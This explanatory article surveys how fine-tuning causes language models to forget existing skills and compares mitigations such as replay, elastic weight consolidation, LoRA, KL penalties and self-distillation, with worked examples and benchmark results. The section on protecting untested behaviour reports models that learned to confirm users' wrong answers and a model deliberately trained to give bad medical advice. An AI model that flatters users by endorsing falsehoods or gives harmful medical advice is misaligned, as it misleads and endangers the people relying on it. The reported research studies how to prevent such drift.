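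The kind of forgetting depended on the new information. When the new people's answers came from both halves, the network's recall of sets A and B declined slowly and steadily rather than collapsing suddenly. In a simpler model that the researchers used to study the mechanism, facts from set B also faded when the new answers came only from B's half. Removing the shared change barely helped, because learning the new facts had altered both the representations of B's facts and the weights used to choose among their answers.

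Speed may therefore help distinguish the two kinds of loss. The model trained by Zheng and colleagues lost nearly all of its Task 0 performance in 150 steps, which suggests that it lost access to the skill. The 4% of answers it still got wrong after retraining at the end of Task 1 are more likely to reflect erasure.

Even facts that seem erased may sometimes be recoverable. Palit and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which training small networks on unrelated associations restored some forgotten ones.

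## How can a model be specialised without losing its other skills?

Developers can preserve most of a model's other skills by mixing old data into the new training, limiting changes to the weights, or keeping the model's outputs close to the base model's. Each method mainly protects the skills that its data or penalty covers, and strong protection can make the new skill harder to learn. Lowering the learning rate is an easier first step, and Joshi and colleagues found that it prevented most forgetting on some tasks. Resets and continual backpropagation preserve a network's ability to learn rather than its existing skills.

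### Replaying old data

Replay mixes data from earlier training, or outputs of the earlier model, into the new training data. In the two-weight model, the error on the replayed old example moved the weights to (3, −1), which suit both tasks.

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes a recent use of replay in a large model. The starting point was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model whose developer, NVIDIA, publishes its training data. Drayson wanted to add Welsh, knowledge of British customs and better use of a computer terminal. The training mixture contained three kinds of replay:

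- 15,000 examples from the instruction-following data that NVIDIA had used to train the model
- 8,200 new answers by the unmodified model to chat and instruction-following prompts
- 2,060 examples of the unmodified model's extended reasoning

Together these made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the recordings of terminal work were much longer. Developers can use the model's own answers even when the original data is unavailable, and they can choose prompts that exercise the skills they want to keep.

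The finished model improved at its target skills without a measured loss elsewhere. Its score rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on Terminal Bench 2 and from 56.0% to 61.3% on a Welsh version of MMLU. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 93.6% to 94.0%. These results do not show how much replay contributed, because Drayson did not train a large model without it. The low learning rate and low-rank adaptation used in training may also have limited forgetting.

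Results were less favourable in trials on a four-billion-parameter model. Without the model's own answers in the training mixture, its IFEval score fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and its GSM8K score from 85.8% to 81.7%. With them, IFEval was 88.2%, but GSM8K was still low at 81.1%. The replayed answers came from chat and instruction-following prompts, so they may have protected only the skills they exercised. Drayson warns that other training settings also changed between these trials, so they are not a controlled test.

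New data can also weaken existing skills despite replay. In a second set of trials, with reasoning switched off, adding Welsh conversations raised the small model's Welsh score from 30.8% to 37.5% but lowered its IFEval score from 79.9% to 76.9%, compared with 83.7% for the base model.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues used a similar approach for agents in *AgentTuning* (2023), training Llama 2 models on a mixture of successful agent attempts and ordinary instructions. Models trained only on the agent attempts did well on familiar agent tasks but generalised poorly to new ones, while models trained on the mixture did well on both. Mixing in general data can therefore help a model handle new settings as well as keep its old skills. Training in a mixture of environments can also help with both.

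### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets unimportant weights change freely and holds important ones near their old values. After training on the old task, the developer estimates each weight's importance F_i, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would alter the model's predictions on the old data. Training on the new task then minimises

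$$L_{\text{new}}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^*)^2,$$

where w* is the set of old weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is a simplified version of the curvature formula for damage. It keeps the curvature for each weight separately and ignores how pairs of weights interact.

The method works well when the new task can use weights that the old task does not depend on. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (1, 1), and the old task is to output 1 for the input (0, 1). The first weight has no effect on that answer, so its importance is 0, and the second has importance 1. The new task is to output 4 for the input (1, 1). Ordinary training raises both weights equally and ends at (2, 2), which doubles the output on the old task. With the penalty, training ends at (3, 1), which gives the correct answer for both tasks.

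The simplification causes trouble in the original two-weight example, in which the old task is to output 2 for (1, 1) and the new one is to output 3 for (1, 0). Both weights matter equally to the old task, so F₁ and F₂ are both 1. With λ = 1, training minimises

$$\tfrac12(3-w_1)^2+\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2,$$

which gives the weights (2, 1). The new output is 2 instead of 3, and the old output is 3 instead of 2. A stronger penalty would protect the old task better but leave the new one further from its target. The solution at (3, −1) requires lowering w₂ to make up for the rise in w₁, and the penalty discourages both changes.

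A penalty that used the full curvature matrix would be ½λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂)², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two weights. It would be zero whenever the changes cancel, so training would reach (3, −1) and solve both tasks. But for a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The simplified version needs only one importance value and one old value for each weight, although the developer still needs data that represents the old skills.

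### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also train without any protection and then average the result with the base model:

$$w=(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,w_{\text{trained}}.$$

The average is the base model at α = 0 and the trained model at α = 1. In the two-weight example, its weights are (1 + 2α, 1), and its loss is 2α² on the old task and 2(1 − α)² on the new one. At α = 1/2, the average has a quarter of the trained model's loss on the old task and keeps three-quarters of its improvement on the new one.

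| Method | Final weights | Old output (target 2) | New output (target 3) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No protection | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Separate importance for each weight, λ = 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Average with α = 0.5 | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Full curvature matrix | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| Replay | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |

Lin and colleagues, who found merging to be the best remedy for skills lost in training with human feedback, varied α and plotted the reward each model earned against the older skills it kept. Using a different α for different groups of layers improved the trade-off further. Averaging needs no old data, and a developer can try many values of α without training again, but choosing one still requires tests of the old skills. The benefit also depends on the loss changing smoothly between the two sets of weights, which is less likely when they are far apart.

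### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the form that a change to the weights can take. If W is one of the model's frozen weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W'=W+BA,$$

where A and B are two thin matrices, and training changes only these. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A and B together have 131,072, or less than 1% as many. The change can respond to at most 16 independent patterns in the matrix's input, and an input that contains none of them passes through unchanged.

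*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compares LoRA with training every weight, using Llama 2 models trained on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, the models trained with LoRA learned substantially less but kept more of their performance in other subjects.

Later results show that LoRA does not guarantee retention. The Llama model whose MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing in the *HyperRepair* experiments had been trained with LoRA. A low-rank change can still be large, and it can affect many skills if they share the patterns it responds to. Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from each weight matrix, and their results suggest that even a rank-one change can hide much of a model's ability.

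### Keeping outputs close to the base model

A KL penalty restricts the model's behaviour but leaves its weights free to change. The penalty should be measured against a frozen copy of the base model, because updates that are each limited only relative to the previous model can add up to a large change. Suppose a policy raises its probability of turning left from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight equal steps. No step has a KL divergence above about 0.011, but the KL divergence of the final policy from the first is about 0.37.

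Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, measured the effect of a penalty tied to the base model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without the penalty, on either tool use or science questions. With the penalty, the model kept more of its older ability in 26 of 32 comparisons and less in five, with one tie. The penalty lowered performance on the new skill by only 1.1 points for tool use and did not lower it for science. The researchers calculated the penalty only on text from the new task, but it helped on unrelated tests. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere.

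### Self-distillation

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, combine the example answers of SFT with the on-policy training of RL, without needing a reward. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only the question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the question and an example answer. It gives the probabilities it would assign to each next token of the student's answer.
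3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If x is the question, c the example answer and y the student's answer, the loss is

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where y_{<t} is everything the student has written before token t.

The method works only if the example makes the teacher better without changing its behaviour much. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them after seeing an example answer. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT on the same examples.

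In their main test of retention, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter model on tool use, then science questions, then medical questions. With SDFT, the model learned each skill and kept its performance on the earlier ones, whereas with SFT its performance on each skill fell quickly once training moved to the next. The paper plots accuracy on a scale from the base model's accuracy to the best that either method reached, so the curves do not show the losses in percentage points.

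The comparison may exaggerate SFT's weakness. In the paper's general procedure, the researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues found that this can lead to more forgetting. Even so, a separate group, Khamis and colleagues, found small losses with SDFT when they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tool use and then science, for 300 steps each. Its tool-use score fell by 2.1 points during the science training and ended at 49.4%, still above the base model's 43.3%. Two tasks are too few to show whether small losses would add up over a longer sequence of tasks.

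In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also does not suit every model. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model learned less with SDFT than with SFT because it could not make good use of the example answers, while the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models did better with SDFT, by four and seven points. The researchers also had difficulty using SDFT to turn an ordinary model into one that writes out its reasoning, since that requires a large change in behaviour.

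The tests by Khamis and colleagues confirm that the new skill can suffer. SDFT beat SFT in five of eight combinations of model and task, but on tool use the small Qwen3 model reached only 52.5% with SDFT and 62.8% with SFT. In the worst case, a model called OLMo3-7B-Think scored 13.6% on science with SDFT, while a modified form of SFT reached 61.9%. *iSDFT* partly addresses this by introducing the teacher's influence gradually. Its target for each token lies between the student's probabilities P and the teacher's T:

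$$Q(v)\propto P(v)^{1-\lambda}\,T(v)^{\lambda}.$$

If the student gives a token probability 0.5, the teacher gives it 0.9, and only one other token is possible, λ = 0.5 produces a target of 0.75. The method chooses λ separately for each token, based on how much the teacher and student disagree. It improved on SDFT in seven of the eight combinations and tied in the other, but OLMo3's science score rose only to 17.1%.

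*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) compares self-distillation and SFT mathematically. Under its assumptions, the two learn a single task about equally well, and self-distillation trades accuracy on that task against retention of earlier knowledge.

### Giving agents help only when they fail

RL usually preserves an agent's old skills well, but the agent learns slowly when it rarely succeeds. Developers therefore often start with SFT on successful examples, which can make the agent forget some of those skills. *TSRL* (Fu, Jiang et al., 2026) instead uses RL throughout and adds SFT only for tasks that the agent keeps failing.

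The agent attempts each task eight times. Training uses RL alone unless all eight attempts fail, in which case it also includes a successful example of that task. An agent with a 5% success rate would fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, compared with about 6% for an agent with a 30% success rate. The weight on the examples also falls to zero over the first 100 training steps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld and then WebShop, and separately in the reverse order. The table gives success rates in percent, starting after training in the first environment.

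| Training in the second environment | ALFWorld (old) | WebShop (new) | WebShop (old) | ALFWorld (new) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None yet | 74.4 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 24.2 |
| SFT | 69.3 | 18.3 | 29.4 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 74.2 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 70.3 | 60.2 | 58.7 | 84.3 |
| TSRL with GRPO | 75.5 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 85.2 |

TSRL kept 5.2 to 9.6 points more of the old skill than SFT followed by GRPO. But GRPO alone already prevented almost all forgetting, so TSRL's main advantage over it was learning the new task faster. In a sequence of three environments, GRPO alone kept slightly more of both old skills than TSRL, but TSRL scored higher in the last environment (31.9% versus 29.3%).

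Fu and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to search the web and tested its mathematical skill. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 18.4% to 12.1% with SFT followed by RL, but only to 17.3% with TSRL. However, TSRL scored 1.1 points lower than SFT followed by RL on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The paper also supports the method with a theorem that sets an upper limit on forgetting, which is lower when training uses fewer examples. Lowering the upper limit does not prove that actual forgetting will be lower, so the measured results are better evidence.

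### Learning how an environment responds

Another way to prepare an agent is to teach it what its actions will do. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains the model to predict the environment's next message after an action, such as the objects it will see when it walks to a table. A separate network compares the meanings of the predicted and real messages, and the model gets a reward of 1 if they are close enough. The agent can learn from its own attempts without example solutions or a signal that it completed the task.

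The researchers compared this with SFT on the same messages, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld. They then tested other skills:

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 77.3 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 71.3 | 68.4 | 69.3 |
| MATH-500 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 75.4 |
| GSM8K | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science) | 32.8 | 25.3 | 28.8 |
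| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

The average loss was 4.9 points with SFT and 1.9 with RL. RL also raised the success rate on household tasks from 13.0% to 32.6%, while SFT lowered it to 2.8%. After further RL on the tasks themselves, the RL version reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for an agent that had skipped the prediction stage.

Part of the difference may come from the format of the training data, since the RL model reasoned before predicting, while the SFT model learned to give the next message immediately. The gap was also much smaller with the stronger Qwen3-8B, which was trained in a customer-service simulation. Neither method lowered any of its scores by more than 2.4 points. The forgetting tests cover only the prediction stage, so they do not measure what the agent lost during the later task training.

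### When protection stops at the examples

Developers can seldom collect old data for everything a model should keep doing, so they usually use a small proxy set of examples instead. In the 2025 post *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested how well such a set protects behaviour it doesn't cover. They were studying alignment with human values, but they treat its loss as a possible form of catastrophic forgetting.

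In one experiment, researchers trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine, even when it gave the right answer if asked directly. The researchers then added examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities, but only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject.

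In a simpler experiment, the researchers taught a model to choose a colour from a point's position and a trigger word from one of seven categories, such as positive emotions. They then reversed the colours for positive emotions only, and accuracy in every other category fell to zero. When they added examples with one word from another category, the model relearned the answers for that word but improved only slightly elsewhere. With five words from a single category, accuracy also rose in some categories the examples left out. More varied examples can therefore protect skills they don't cover, but a developer cannot assume that they will.

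How training uses the proxy set also matters. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects, using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these into the training data was not enough to stop the bad behaviour from spreading. Giving them more weight stopped it, but the model then learned less of the intended task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off than mixing or any of the more complex methods they tested. It may work better because it preserves the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while an example answer specifies only one. They still found a trade-off with every method, and their results for the Gemma model varied widely between runs.

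### Skills that nobody tests

The same limit applies to the other methods. Replay protects the skills that its examples exercise, and elastic weight consolidation protects performance on the tasks used to estimate each weight's importance. LoRA and weight averaging restrict changes more generally, but developers still choose LoRA's rank or the value of α for averaging by testing particular skills.

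Nobody can test every skill a general model had before training. If training badly damaged 1% of those skills, a check of 50 chosen at random would miss the damage about 60% of the time. Real benchmarks are not a random sample either, because developers tend to use the same few. After other researchers reported that self-distillation can harm difficult reasoning, Khamis and colleagues added ten tests of mathematics and programming to the six in the original SDFT paper. Their method improved the average score on nine of the ten. Scores on GSM8K, one of the easier tests, fell with every method they tried.

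### Keeping specialists separate

Developers can avoid overwriting a model's other skills by leaving the base model unchanged and storing a separate model or LoRA adapter for each speciality. Switching off an adapter restores the base model exactly, including skills that were never tested. Adapters are also small enough to store in large numbers, while each full copy of the model takes as much space as the original.

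The system must then choose the right specialist for each request. Suppose each adapter scores 90% on its own task and 30% on any other. If the system chooses correctly 95% of the time, the average score is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%. The loss here is only 3 percentage points, but it grows when requests are ambiguous or specialities overlap.

Some requests need several skills at once. A French speaker who asks about the carbohydrates in a meal needs the accuracy of Tang and colleagues' nutrition models, but those models had almost stopped replying in the user's language. The base model would reply in French but give a worse estimate. Having the base model revise the specialist's answer, as Tang and colleagues did, can combine the two models' skills. Separate adapters also do not share what they learn, so improving one does not help the others.
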